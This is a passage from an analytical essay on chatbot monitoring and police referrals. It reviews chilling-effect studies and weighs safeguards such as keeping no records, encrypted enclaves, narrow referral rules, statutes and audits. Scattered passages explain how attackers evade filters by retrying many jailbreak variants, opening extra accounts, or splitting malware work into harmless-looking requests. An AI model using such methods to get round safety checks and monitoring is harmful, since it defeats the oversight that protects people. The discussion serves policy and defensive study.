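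Informal pressure would be the easiest way to obstruct a march organizer. An official could ask the provider to stop its chatbot from helping people "interfere with federal officers", and the provider could add this to its list of prohibited uses within weeks. The chatbot would then refuse to help her with the route, and the provider might ban her after several attempts. She could write the leaflet herself, so the march would probably go ahead. If she sued, she would have to show that the official had caused the refusal, which the users in *Murthy* failed to do.

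Under direct control, officials could do all of this at once and add her name to a police file. A student in Shanghai who made similar requests would already be close to that position. The chatbot would probably refuse to plan the march, and the provider could suspend her after the third attempt. If the provider considered the plan illegal, it would have to keep a record and report her, and her account would be linked to her phone number.

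## Whether being monitored makes people censor themselves

Even if the student in Chicago never faces a warrant or a widened filter, she might decide not to ask a chatbot about her march after reading Tech Times UK's report on the Florida woman who treated Claude as a diary and was arrested. Lawyers call it a chilling effect when people give up lawful speech or inquiry because they fear being watched or punished. It can happen even if no official looks at a chat, and it is hard to detect because logs don't include the questions people decide not to ask.

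Researchers have fairly good evidence that some people avoid sensitive subjects after learning about government surveillance. They know much less about how many people do so or for how long, and they have hardly begun to study the effect on chatbot users.

### Why a lawful question goes unasked

Someone with a lawful but alarming question usually can't tell whether anybody will read it, what a reader would find suspicious, or whether the worst outcome is a refusal or a police visit. In 1978 the legal scholar Frederick Schauer based his account of the chilling effect on this kind of uncertainty. Courts and officials make mistakes, so a person can obey the law and still end up in trouble, and cautious people stay well away from the line. On this account, the student asks her question only if

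v > r × C

where v is what the answer is worth to her, r is the chance of trouble as she sees it, and C is what the trouble would cost her.

Referrals are too rare to deter many people by this test. OpenAI's third-quarter figure implies a little over 800 a year. ChatGPT and similar systems have more than 400 million weekly users, according to *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025), so the average user's risk is roughly one in 500,000 a year. If a police visit would cost the student $20,000 in legal fees and lost work, the expected cost at that risk is 4 cents. But she isn't an average user, because she wants to write about federal buildings and arrests, and OpenAI doesn't publish how the risk varies by subject. If she guesses that her question carries a risk of one in 1,000, she will ask it only if the answer is worth more than $20 to her.

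In *Understanding Chilling Effects* (2022), the law professor Jonathon Penney argues that fear of punishment explains only part of the chilling effect, which he describes as conformity to social norms. People who feel watched, and don't know what the watcher expects, do what they believe is normal. They may go quiet, or keep talking but say more conventional things.

A believable promise that nobody will get into trouble for lawful questions should remove most of the self-censorship if Schauer is right, but if Penney is right, a student may still not ask, to avoid looking like the sort of person who asks such things.

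Both accounts are hard to test. The legal scholar Daniel Solove pointed out in 2007 that nobody can know for certain what people would have said if the government had left them alone. Researchers can ask them, but anyone can claim to have been chilled. American courts have mostly refused to hear such claims. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court ruled that people who objected to the army's surveillance of civilians could not sue over a "subjective" chill without a specific harm. It dismissed a challenge to NSA surveillance on similar grounds in 2013.

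### Wikipedia and Google after Snowden

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), revealed that the agency was collecting data from large internet companies. In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) used the publicity as a natural experiment. He picked 48 English Wikipedia articles that matched terrorism keywords the Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor the media, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". He counted their monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014, totalling over 81 million. The monthly average was about 19 per cent lower after the disclosures than before.

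That comparison ignores trends, so Penney also fitted an equation of this form:

views = a + b·t + c·D + d·s

Here, t is the number of months since the study began, D is 0 before the disclosures and 1 after them, and s is the number of months since the disclosures. The coefficient c measures the sudden drop, and d measures any change in the monthly trend. With all 48 articles, the drop was about 995,000 views, or a third of the total for May 2013. The trend did not change significantly.

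Two wars in Gaza had sent huge numbers of readers to the article on Hamas, so Penney removed it from the analysis. The drop shrank to 24 per cent, but the trend now reversed, from a gain of about 41,000 views a month to a loss of 26,000. Removing the article was reasonable, since interest in a war tells us little about fear of the NSA, but the evidence for a lasting effect depends on leaving out that one article of the 48.

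English Wikipedia as a whole lost about 15 per cent of its views that June, which leaves roughly 10 percentage points that Penney can attribute to fear. He also compared the 30 most sensitive terrorism articles with articles on less alarming subjects. Views of articles on infrastructure, such as bridges and port authorities, fell by only 2 per cent. Views of articles on domestic security agencies fell by 19 per cent in one version of the analysis and 7 per cent in another, but neither fall was statistically significant. Views of the terrorism articles fell by 26 and 25 per cent in the same two versions, which is 7 or 18 points more than the fall for the security agency articles.

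Part of that gap may be due to the Boston Marathon bombing rather than surveillance. The bombing happened in April 2013, seven weeks before the first disclosures, and probably drew people to articles about terrorism. Some of the later fall may have happened because that interest faded.

Penney also asked 415 people online how likely they would be to avoid each subject if they knew the government was monitoring them. The average was 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely), so respondents on average leaned towards reading the article anyway. This fits a modest drop in views better than a large one. The study is decent evidence that a minority of readers stayed away, but it doesn't reliably show how large that minority was.

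Searches on Google changed in the same direction, but by less. *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2014) compared the popularity of 282 search terms in eleven countries before and after the disclosures. Independent raters had scored each term for sensitivity. According to StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), the paper's early version found that Americans searched slightly less for terms that might interest the government, while their searches overall kept growing, and found no such change in other countries. StatsChat called it "a wild exaggeration" to say that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words.

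The estimated fall in searches also changed between drafts. Penney cites a later draft, in which the fall was 5 per cent. In another draft, it was roughly 10 per cent for the search terms most likely to get someone into trouble with the government. Google's public data give only the relative popularity of a search, so nobody can convert either figure into a number of people.

### Speaking up when somebody may be watching

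An experiment by Elizabeth Stoycheff, a media researcher at Wayne State University, comes closer to separating fear from conformity. Elektor's *Online Surveillance Has Chilling Effect, Study Finds* describes how she reminded some of her 255 participants that the government might be monitoring what they did online. She then showed all of them a fictional Facebook post about American airstrikes against Islamic State in Iraq and asked whether they would comment on it.

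The reminder most clearly affected people who thought surveillance was justified. They became more willing to speak when they believed most people agreed with them, and less willing when they believed they were in the minority. People who merely tolerated surveillance reacted the same way, but less strongly. Wayne State's *Professor Elizabeth Stoycheff dissects how online government surveillance affects social media* links this to the "spiral of silence", people's tendency to keep quiet when they hold a minority view.

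This result favours Penney's account. The people who conformed were those who supported surveillance, and somebody who trusts the government to watch people has little reason to fear arrest over a Facebook comment. But Stoycheff measured what people said they would do about an invented post, shortly after reminding them about surveillance. Few people get such reminders in daily life. The groups were also fairly small, because the 255 participants were divided by both opinion and treatment.

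People also keep quiet about politics without being reminded of surveillance. The Pew Research Center asked 1,801 American adults whether they would discuss Snowden's disclosures. Eighty-six per cent were willing to do so in person, but only 42 per cent of Facebook and Twitter users were willing to post about them. Users who expected their followers to disagree were even less willing. Researchers who only counted withheld posts could mistake this ordinary caution for fear of the state.

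### Activists who know they are targets

Interviews can show how self-censorship affects a political movement, which page-view counts cannot. Murray, Fussey and colleagues interviewed 32 people in Uganda and 12 in Zimbabwe for *The Chilling Effects of Surveillance and Human Rights* (2023). All were journalists, opposition politicians or campaigners who had been under government surveillance or strongly suspected they had.

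Most respondents said they censored themselves, but the effects on their relationships may matter more. People avoided anyone they believed the state was watching, and those under surveillance noticed others avoiding them. Groups lost the trust they needed to organise. A government can therefore isolate an activist without arresting her, by letting her friends suspect that it reads her messages.

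Murray and colleagues also found that people held back just to avoid the state's attention, without expecting detention or worse. Stevens, Fussey and Murray (2023) describe diverse reactions among Zimbabweans in *‘I started seeing shadows everywhere’*, and people may change how they take part in politics without giving it up.

The interviews can't show how common these effects are, because the researchers chose people who had reason to feel watched, in countries known for repressing critics, and had no comparison group. Murray and colleagues argue that similar effects are likely elsewhere, though perhaps weaker, and that people at odds with the state will feel them most. That seems plausible, but most ChatGPT users in Toronto have much less reason to be afraid than a campaigner in Kampala.

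### Results that point the other way

Many studies of the "privacy paradox" find that people say they care about privacy and then give their data away. Penney lists several of them as evidence against his own conclusion. In one, Facebook users who knew the risks still disclosed a lot about themselves. In another, an experiment by Yoan Hermstrüwer and Stephan Dickert, people did not behave more conventionally when threatened with having embarrassing behaviour published online. Most of this work concerns privacy from companies and other users, though, and people who don't mind advertisers seeing their data may still mind the police seeing it.

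In Penney's data, excluding the Hamas article, views of the terrorism articles were still falling 14 months after the disclosures. This is some evidence against the view, held by some researchers, that any chilling effect will fade as people get used to being watched. But 14 months is too short to distinguish a permanent change from a slow recovery, and over longer periods it is harder to attribute changes in what people read to one event.

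### What people tell chatbots

The evidence on chatbots so far mostly shows people confiding in them. In DuckDuckGo's *The AI Privacy Problem* (2026), a survey of nearly 2,000 American adults, 32 per cent of AI users said they had told a chatbot something they had kept from people such as close friends, parents or doctors. DuckDuckGo sells private chat and has an interest in alarming people, but independent research also finds that people disclose a lot. In the experiment in *Disclose with Care* (2026), a chatbot interviewed 188 people about a sensitive topic, and they shared more personal information than they needed to. They disclosed less when an AI tool helped them edit the transcript afterwards, which suggests that some hadn't meant to reveal so much.

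People who distrust chatbots still confide in them. Tran and colleagues surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users, of whom 82 per cent considered their conversations sensitive. On average, the users doubted that these conversations would stay private, yet nearly half had discussed their health with ChatGPT, 19 per cent had discussed politics and 13 per cent had discussed legal questions. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) found that the women it studied asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health, and sometimes preferred them to doctors, despite concerns including that chatbots might censor information about abortion in some states.

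This evidence doesn't rule out an effect from monitoring, because many users don't know about it. Only 25 per cent of DuckDuckGo's respondents realised that the police can subpoena AI chats. The survey appeared in August 2026, a month before the Florida arrest. Bot Mutiny reported that OpenAI published its referral figure only on October 30, so researchers have had little time to study how users reacted.

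Growth in total chatbot use is a poor test of whether people are censoring themselves. TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026) reports a Pew finding that 49 per cent of American adults use chatbots, up from 33 per cent two years earlier. ABC News' *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026) also describes rising use, including for health questions, and Angus Reid (2026) found that Canadians were using AI more than in October 2025. All three reports predate the Florida arrest, so they cannot show its effect. Growth in the number of users can also hide self-censorship. If the number of users rises by 48 per cent, as Pew's figures imply, and each user asks 10 per cent fewer political questions, the total number of political questions still rises by a third (1.48 × 0.9 = 1.33).

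There seems to be no published experiment in which researchers tell some users their chats may go to the police, then compare what those users ask with what others ask. Such a study would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give everyone the same medical, legal and political tasks, vary only the notice at the top of the screen, and count how many people rephrase or skip the sensitive ones.

#### Whether chatbots should chill more or less

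A chatbot conversation reveals more than a search. Someone who searches for "thallium poisoning" could be a novelist or a worried parent, but if she exchanges forty messages with a chatbot, its provider may know about her marriage, her debts and her anger at her husband. Her account may also hold everything else she has asked that year. A user who understood this would see more risk in asking one alarming question than a Wikipedia reader would, since reading Wikipedia doesn't require an account.

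Unlike Wikipedia, Claude also refuses some questions. When it does, the user learns that something in her question looked dangerous, and she may wonder whether anyone else has noticed. Most users will rarely have a question refused because of concerns about weapons, but biologists will far more often.

Other features of chatbots should make the effect smaller. A chatbot is available at any hour and doesn't repeat conversations to the user's friends, so users easily forget that a company runs it. Fear of disagreement should matter less in a private chat than on Facebook, where hundreds of acquaintances may read a comment. Users can also explain why they are asking a question during a long conversation. A nurse who has spent twenty minutes describing her patient may feel safer asking about a lethal dose than if she had to type the question into a search box without that context.

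Because of these features, users probably censor themselves only a little until they hear about a case like their own, and then censor themselves heavily. This is a guess, but it would fit both the survey evidence that users confide in AI systems and the behaviour of activists who know they are targets.

### Whether a narrow rule chills less

If people censor themselves because they fear punishment, a narrow and well-publicised rule should deter less speech than a vague one. If a provider reported only people who sought detailed help with listed pathogens and nerve agents, the Chicago student could be sure that her march was safe to discuss. Under OpenAI's flexible criteria, she has to guess how a reviewer would read a question about what to do if the police use force.

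If a provider convinced people that it looked only for weapons, they might censor themselves only on that subject. Penney's comparison groups offer some indirect support for this. The government's keyword list covered infrastructure as well as terrorism, but readers kept opening the articles on bridges and port authorities. They had learned from the news that the government was looking for terrorism, and they seem to have avoided articles on that subject for this reason.

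A good purpose may not be enough to reassure users about monitoring. Tran and colleagues asked each participant to rate 30 invented scenarios in which ChatGPT conversations were shared, varying who received the data and why. Participants found "fighting terrorism" no more acceptable as a purpose than improving the product, and a government agency no less acceptable as a recipient than a hospital. Procedure mattered more. Collecting the data without telling users lowered the average rating by about 4 points out of 100, and leaving in details that identified them lowered it by 2. These differences are small, and the study measured what people approve of rather than whether they would change what they type.

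A precise rule can also frighten the people it covers. In a 2017 survey, Penney asked Americans how they would react to several hypothetical kinds of regulation. The two strongest chilling effects came from government surveillance and from legal notices addressed to the respondent personally, which are highly specific threats. A rule confined to dangerous pathogens probably wouldn't affect the student, but it could deter a virologist, who would know that it applied to her.

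Publicizing a monitoring rule also tells people about monitoring they hadn't noticed, so a well-known narrow rule could at first lead more people to censor themselves than a vague one buried in a privacy policy. But keeping users ignorant is a bad way to protect them, and it stops working as soon as the next arrest makes the news. A narrow rule is better mainly because it gives far fewer people a reason to worry.

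### People who need to ask alarming questions

Most users who avoid asking a chatbot a question lose only the few minutes it takes to use a search engine instead, but the harm is greater for people whose work requires alarming questions. A laboratory technician who has spilled a culture needs to know what to do next, and shouldn't hesitate before typing the organism's name. If she depends on the chatbot for her job, she may worry more about losing her account than about the police, and the safety question is then the easiest one to skip.

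Journalists ask how extremists recruit and how smugglers move weapons, and they may avoid such questions if they think they are being monitored. After Edward Snowden's leaks, the writers' organisation PEN American Center surveyed about 520 American writers, and roughly one in six said they had avoided writing or speaking about a subject because of surveillance. The true share may be lower, because PEN campaigns on the issue and worried writers were probably more likely to reply. Even a much lower share would matter, because when one writer drops an article, many readers lose it.

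Protest organisers often ask questions to stay within the law, such as whether a march needs a permit or when the police can order a crowd to leave. Monitoring can backfire if it discourages these questions, because an organiser who is afraid to ask is more likely to break a rule by accident. The findings from Uganda and Zimbabwe also suggest that volunteers might avoid an organiser if they thought her account was under review.

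### When deterrence is the aim

A defender of monitoring can reply that it should deter some people, such as a man who wants to ask a chatbot how to poison a reservoir. Many people would accept some loss of privacy for this. The Logic (2026) surveyed its subscribers, who aren't representative of Canadians, and found that 77 per cent wanted chatbot companies to be required to report suspected imminent violence, though nearly all had doubts about trusting those companies with their privacy. The Angus Reid Institute (2026) asked Canadians about a lower threshold. A third would require companies to report "potentially illegal" activity, while 45 per cent would limit the duty to actually illegal activity.

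Monitoring can also make some people speak more freely. In Penney's 2017 survey, women's answers suggested that a law against cyberbullying might make them more willing to share things online. A woman whose ex-husband uses a chatbot to plan how to stalk her might likewise feel freer to speak if she knew the provider would report him.

But fear also deters people who aren't dangerous. After allowing for the general fall in Wikipedia's traffic, Penney's estimate amounts to about 290,000 missing views in a month. Even if a hundred of those would have come from people planning attacks, which is surely far too many, more than 99.9 per cent would have come from other people. The attackers would also have lost little, since an encyclopedia article on dirty bombs doesn't teach anyone to build one.

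A chatbot could give an attacker much more help than that, but refusals already withhold most of it. Deterrence adds the most where the filter is weak. Someone who expects to be identified may try ten jailbreaks instead of several hundred, which could decide whether he succeeds. But a careful plotter who fears a referral may move to a model on his own computer, where no provider can refuse him or notice what he is doing.

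## Which limits could keep monitoring narrow, and what they would cost

A government that takes over an AI provider gets everything the provider has stored and can change how the system works. No safeguard can stop a powerful enough government from changing the system, but a provider can limit what the government gets by storing little data. Laws can restrict much more than storage, including whom a provider reports and what the police do with those reports, but they work only while officials and judges obey them. Almost every limit also reduces protection against real attackers.

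### Refusing without keeping a record

The simplest limit is for the model to refuse dangerous requests and for the provider to keep no records, not even a name or a score. Classifiers like Anthropic's need only the exchange, so a provider could do this today. Software would still read every message, and somebody could still change what it blocks. But authorities with a warrant or an emergency request would find nothing, and the provider would have nobody to report. If a government then ordered the provider to start keeping records, they would begin on the date of the order, which would protect people who had organised a march the year before.

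The main drawback of not counting blocked requests is that an attacker can keep trying. If one disguised request in 1,000 gets past the filter, someone who sends 500 variations has about a 39 per cent chance (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰) of getting at least one answer. If the provider suspends an account after ten blocked requests, the chance falls to about 1 per cent. Real attempts aren't independent, and one answer is far from enough to build a weapon, but repeated attempts are clearly more likely to succeed against a filter that keeps no count.

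Short retention is a compromise. A provider that deletes everything after 30 days can still notice hundreds of variations of a request sent in one evening, and a government that seizes its records gets one month of conversations instead of several years. But the provider can quickly lengthen the period, and a court can suspend deletion, as one did in the New York Times's case against OpenAI. Short retention also gives up some protection against misuse, because a reviewer may need to see how a six-month project began to understand it.

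### Whether a provider has to remember accounts

The strongest objection to keeping no records is that people can split a dangerous project into harmless-looking requests. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes Russian-speaking criminals developing malware. ChatGPT refused their openly malicious requests, so they asked for components that also have legitimate uses, such as code that runs a program in a computer's memory or reads a browser's saved passwords. The conversations looked more suspicious when taken together, because a few accounts kept returning to the same code, which suggested continuing development rather than occasional testing. To detect this kind of misuse, OpenAI concentrates on patterns of behaviour rather than single exchanges.

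This is good evidence that splitting up a project can defeat a filter that checks one exchange at a time. It is weaker evidence about catastrophic misuse, because OpenAI found no sign that ChatGPT had given these criminals abilities they could not have got elsewhere. Still, someone working on a pathogen would also ask many ordinary laboratory questions, so keeping some record of an account's past activity is probably worthwhile for the most dangerous subjects.

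A provider can have that memory without letting its staff read conversations. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a system for business customers called Private Safety Processing. The customer stores the conversations, or OpenAI stores them encrypted under keys that only the customer holds. Software looks for patterns across related requests and sends OpenAI only the type of activity and its severity. A customer who thinks an alert is wrong can show OpenAI the relevant text. Images flagged as possible child sexual abuse are an exception, because OpenAI has to report them.

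Anthropic announced a similar scheme in September 2026 in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Conversations can stay in the customer's own cloud account, and software checks a rolling window of them for signs of cyberattacks, biological weapons or stolen passwords. Alerts go to the customer, whose staff investigate. This works for a bank that wants to know if an employee is misusing Claude, but it would be useless for an individual subscriber, because the alert would go to the person planning the attack.

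Both schemes remove the provider's readable records, but the rule for choosing targets can still be changed as easily as before. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* points out that software written by the provider still has to unlock and read the data, wherever it is stored, and that neither company had published an independent audit. OpenAI's short alerts could also be enough for repression. If a government made the company add a category for protest, an alert such as "protest planning, high severity" would identify the account without including any of the conversation's text.

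Businesses got these protections partly because many of them declined to use Claude Fable 5 when Anthropic first required 30 days' data retention. Ordinary users have less bargaining power, and OpenAI's system doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

A consumer version is possible in principle. The provider could give each account a random number, store only a count of its recent flags in each dangerous subject, and delete the count after 30 days. The account wouldn't need a name, because cryptographers have known since the 1980s how to let customers prove that they have paid without revealing who they are. But an attacker can open more accounts. With 20 accounts and ten attempts on each, his chance of success in the earlier example rises from 1 per cent to 18 per cent, which is still less than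 half his chance if the provider kept no count.

### Encrypted assistants

In May 2026 Meta launched Incognito Chat, a mode of its Meta AI chatbot in which, it says, even Meta cannot read the conversation. The model still needs readable text, so Meta decrypts each message inside an "enclave", a part of a server that the hardware closes off from the rest of the machine and from Meta's own administrators. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026) explains the steps:

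1. The user's phone contacts Meta through a relay run by another company, Fastly. The relay knows who is asking but not what, and Meta receives the encrypted request without learning who sent it.
2. Before sending any content, the phone asks the server's hardware to certify which code the enclave is running. If this doesn't match a version that Meta has publicly logged, the phone sends nothing.
3. The enclave decrypts the message, produces an answer, encrypts it and erases everything.

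Classifiers can run inside the enclave. Meta's check both the request and the answer, and can trigger a refusal that Meta never sees. The system can also temporarily block someone who keeps trying to get around the safeguards. A probe like Anthropic's should work there too, since the enclave already computes the model's activations. Biderman, Narayan and Ré (2025) found in *Mind the Trust Gap* that running a chatbot inside an enclave adds negligible delay once the model is fairly large.

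A safety check can also run on data that stays encrypted. *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (2026) tested a system that lets an outside auditor check what an AI agent is about to do. Each encrypted scoring operation took 0.176 seconds on average. In a separate accuracy test, the system scored 0.84 on a scale where 1 means it catches every harmful action and raises no false alarms. The encryption hides the data from the auditor, but the agent still needs readable text somewhere.

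An encrypted assistant like Meta's removes the records that identify users and the channel to the police. It doesn't stop anyone from changing what gets filtered, because a filter against protest would work just as well inside an enclave. But if the certificate covers the classifier along with the rest of the code, Meta has to log a new version before it can change the filter, and researchers can notice. Critics of Apple's photo scanner had complained that its users would get no such warning.

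The protection depends on the hardware and on several companies behaving well. The security firm Trail of Bits found 28 problems in Meta's system, including eight serious ones, one of which could have exposed the enclave's memory. Meta fixed those eight before launch. Another firm, NCC Group, noted that users are anonymous only if Meta and the relay don't collude. Everyone also has to trust the chip manufacturer, although *Double Blind Evals* (2026) notes that the manufacturer's layer is the same for every user, so an operator can't use it to single out one person. The Next Web's *Meta launches Incognito Chat on WhatsApp* adds that researchers have repeatedly found attacks on similar systems and that no court has yet tested whether this one would protect users against a subpoena.

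In exchange, Meta gives up almost all investigation. Its filters will miss ambiguous requests, new jailbreaks and requests disguised as fiction, and no staff will find them later. Incognito Chat also keeps no history, which is a loss for users. Axios' *OpenAI weighs encryption for temporary chats* (2025) describes a similar tradeoff for ChatGPT, whose long-term memory depends on OpenAI having access to the user's data.

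Encryption doesn't necessarily stop a company from reporting users to the police. OpenAI plans to encrypt ChatGPT messages so that even the company can't ordinarily read them. But Privacy Guides' *OpenAI Announces Plans for "Client-Side Encryption" for ChatGPT* (2025) quotes the company as saying that automated systems might still pass threats to life, plans to harm others and cybersecurity threats to a small team of reviewers. A government could try to widen that exception, just as it could try to widen today's referral rules.

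### Narrow subjects and vetted scientists

A provider that keeps records can still restrict what it looks for. Categories based on dangerous technical abilities are hard to use against protesters, but the monitoring system stays in place, and whoever controls the list of categories can add a political one. A technical list helps mainly because a political category would look out of place among pathogens and nerve agents, which would give an auditor or an employee a clear reason to object.

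A narrow filter burdens biologists and security researchers most, and a provider can reduce that burden by checking who they are. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists Claude Mythos 5.2 as available only to approved partners, while anyone can use Fable 5.2, which is the same model with stronger safeguards. Vetted researchers have to identify themselves, but this makes it easier for the provider to leave everyone else anonymous. The provider can also apply a stricter filter to the public, because the people with the best reasons to ask dangerous questions have another way to get answers.

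Vetting favours people with a respected employer over students and independent researchers. It can also miss dangerous people. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He would have passed almost any credential check. Vetted users who work with the most dangerous material should therefore accept more monitoring than others, as they already do in laboratories.

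### The school shooting that a narrow rule would miss

If providers referred people only for catastrophic misuse, they would not report someone planning to shoot children at a school. After Tumbler Ridge, this is the hardest objection for a supporter of narrow monitoring to answer. OpenAI makes a little over 800 referrals a year. If one in 100 prevents a killing, a catastrophic-only rule would lead to about eight more deaths a year. Those deaths are much less speculative than the danger of a future dictatorship.

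Even without referrals, a model can refuse to help, urge the user to talk to somebody and offer a crisis line. This might sometimes be enough, but it won't stop a person who already has a gun. It would be better to allow referrals for a separate, narrow category of threats to life, and only when there is specific evidence such as an intended victim or a weapon. That rule would hardly ever cover a protester.

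The exception expands monitoring, because a provider can't find such threats without looking for them. Violent intentions are much harder to define than nerve agents, so a classifier for them will flag novelists and angry spouses, and staff will have to read what they wrote. The provider also has to be able to identify the user. To limit the damage, it could delete a case as soon as a reviewer dismisses it and keep records of threats apart from its records on weapons.

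The provider should publish the threshold for both kinds of referral. Employees, journalists and courts could then compare the company's conduct with the threshold, although publishing it doesn't remove any of the four components. A provider can quietly reinterpret its own policy, as the example of "imminent" shows, so a threshold is more reliable if a legislature writes it into law.

### What a statute could add

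The fullest proposal for such a law comes from de Mello Barreto, writing for the Institute for Law and AI. He offers it as speculation about the safeguards a monitoring law might need if courts protect chatbot conversations more strongly than bank records:

- Automated systems would scan only for predefined signs of catastrophic risk, such as attempts to build biological weapons or hack critical infrastructure.
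- Providers could not send the government unflagged conversations in bulk.
- They would delete the data after a fixed period unless a warrant preserved it.
- The police could use the data only to prevent catastrophic harm, even if they came across evidence of something else.
- Independent boards would watch for the gradual spread of monitoring to new purposes.
- Users could sue if somebody improperly accessed or shared their data.

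He thinks such extensive safeguards may be unnecessary. But he argues that clear rules could protect privacy better than the current arrangement, where each company interprets its own policies and may give the government more than it has to.

A law like this would keep all four components but restrict how people use them. The warrant requirement is the easiest part to defend. It stops agencies from getting conversations with a subpoena. It causes some delay, but an exception for emergencies covers cases where delay could kill someone. A legislature could also require a judge's approval before a provider gives the police a user's name on its own initiative, though De Mello Barreto doesn't propose this. OpenAI made just over two referrals a day worldwide in the third quarter, so judges could easily handle the number.

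#### Limiting what the police may do with the data

A promise to limit how data is used can fail if it isn't written into law, as happened in Singapore. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the government said its TraceTogether app would be used only to trace infections. In January 2021 it admitted that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations and had done so in a murder case. After public anger, parliament restricted police use to seven categories of serious crime, which was still much broader than the original promise.

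Germany has done better with the data from its motorway toll for lorries. The toll law forbids using the data for anything else, including criminal cases. When a man was shooting at vehicles on the motorways, investigators had to set up their own number-plate readers, and they arrested him in 2013. The rule held under considerable pressure, but it probably left a dangerous man free for longer.

De Mello Barreto's version would have a similar drawback. An officer checking a suspected bioweapon plot might read that the user is beating his child, and few people would want her to ignore it. A legislature could let the police protect someone in immediate danger while barring prosecutors from using the conversation as evidence of any lesser crime. Excluding the evidence would remove much of the temptation to look for such crimes, but it wouldn't protect people whom a government wants to harass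 without taking them to court.

The right to sue fills part of that gap, as long as users learn what happened to their data. Illinois lets people sue companies that collect facial data without consent. Facebook agreed to pay $650 million to settle one such case, and in 2021 it shut down its facial recognition system, though it also faced other pressure. A similar law could make a provider more hesitant to hand over a protester's chats. It would have to cover reckless referrals as well as leaks to offset the incentive to report too much.

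#### Suspects who change providers

De Mello Barreto also worries that somebody banned by one provider can go to another, so he wants a central system through which developers can warn each other. One model is California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill would have required developers to report AI safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

This would fix a weakness, but a central file of suspicious users is also what a repressive government would want. Companies can share much of the useful information without naming anyone. For example, Anthropic published a detailed account of an influence campaign it had exposed, which allowed OpenAI to link that campaign to one it had disrupted itself. Sharing methods works against organised groups and new jailbreaks, but not against a lone attacker who behaves like thousands of other people.

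### Independent audits and published results

An auditor could check whether a provider was monitoring politics by sending its classifiers several thousand questions about marches, strikes and elections and counting the flags. This would be more reliable than reading the list of forbidden subjects, because a classifier may flag things that aren't on the list. The provider could then use hardware certificates like Meta's to prove that it runs the classifier the auditor tested. Audits should reduce safety very little, because the full list could stay confidential so that attackers don't learn from it.

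Some of the access needed to audit monitoring for political repression already exists. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate the company's models, safeguards and monitoring systems from the inside. Assessors normally check whether a safeguard catches enough, but to audit for repression they would also have to check whether it catches things it shouldn't.

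Publishing the outcomes of referrals would help show whether the threshold for referring people is too low. For each country and type of threat, a provider could report how many people it referred, how many the police visited, arrested or charged, and how many they cleared. If the police cleared 190 out of 200, the threshold would probably be too low. The police would have to tell the provider what happened in each case. In small countries the figures might identify someone, so the provider would need to combine some of the figures.

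Auditors and published figures cannot physically stop a government from widening the monitoring. In January 2025 President Trump removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews American counterterrorism programmes, leaving it without a quorum. A government can also forbid a company to publish the figures. But if an auditor is removed or a figure suddenly stops appearing, users can take that as a warning and leave.

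### Models that nobody monitors

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, where no provider sees the requests. If such a model were good enough to guide someone through making a pathogen, careful attackers would use it, and monitoring ChatGPT and Claude would mainly cover careless attackers and ordinary users.

Some users already combine hosted models with downloaded ones. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), people who misuse its models may use different models at different stages of an operation. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, so limiting provider monitoring gives up less protection than it seems to.

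Monitoring still has some use, because the largest models need expensive hardware and plenty of criminals are careless. If downloadable models trail the best ones by several months, a filter on the best ones also gives governments and laboratories that much time to prepare. But blocking alone is enough to provide this time. A long-lasting archive of conversations does little against people who never used the service, and it remains just as dangerous to critics of a government.

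Defences outside the chatbot work no matter which model an attacker used. For example, companies that make DNA to order can check each order against the sequences of dangerous pathogens. Few protesters order DNA, so this screening would rarely affect them.

### The repression that monitoring has exposed

Monitoring can also reveal what repressive governments are doing. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes banned accounts that appeared to belong to people connected with Chinese government bodies. One user asked for promotional material for a "probe" that would scan social media for political, ethnic and religious content. Another asked for help with a proposal to compare transport bookings with police records and give early warning of travel by "high-risk" people connected with the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. Others tried to find out who was funding a critical X account and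 who had organised a petition in Mongolia, but ChatGPT gave them only public information. OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had built either system, and it called the findings a limited snapshot.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user associated with Chinese law enforcement who had ChatGPT polish progress reports on "cyber special operations" against critics in China and abroad. The reports mentioned 300 operators in one province and more than 100 tactics. Operators claimed to have spread a fake obituary of a living dissident and to have posed as American immigration officials to intimidate another. OpenAI found public posts that matched several of these claims. One unit reported more than 50,000 posts, but fewer than 150 of them got over 300 shares or comments.

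A provider that only blocked requests and kept no records would lose this benefit. Dissidents and social media companies can use such reports to recognise the tactics. But exposing an operation does not necessarily prevent it. In October 2025, ChatGPT refused to help the same user plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. About two weeks later he returned with a report showing that the campaign had gone ahead. His reports also described colleagues using models such as DeepSeek and Qwen on their own computers, where OpenAI could not have seen what they were doing.

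AI systems could also refuse harmful requests much more reliably, which wouldn't require keeping any records. In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, Hussain and Vincent (2026) gave ChatGPT 55 plainly worded requests for help with surveillance, such as planning a hidden network of microphones in an apartment. It gave substantial guidance for 33 of them. The researchers did not choose the requests to be representative, so this isn't a general failure rate, but it shows considerable room for improvement.

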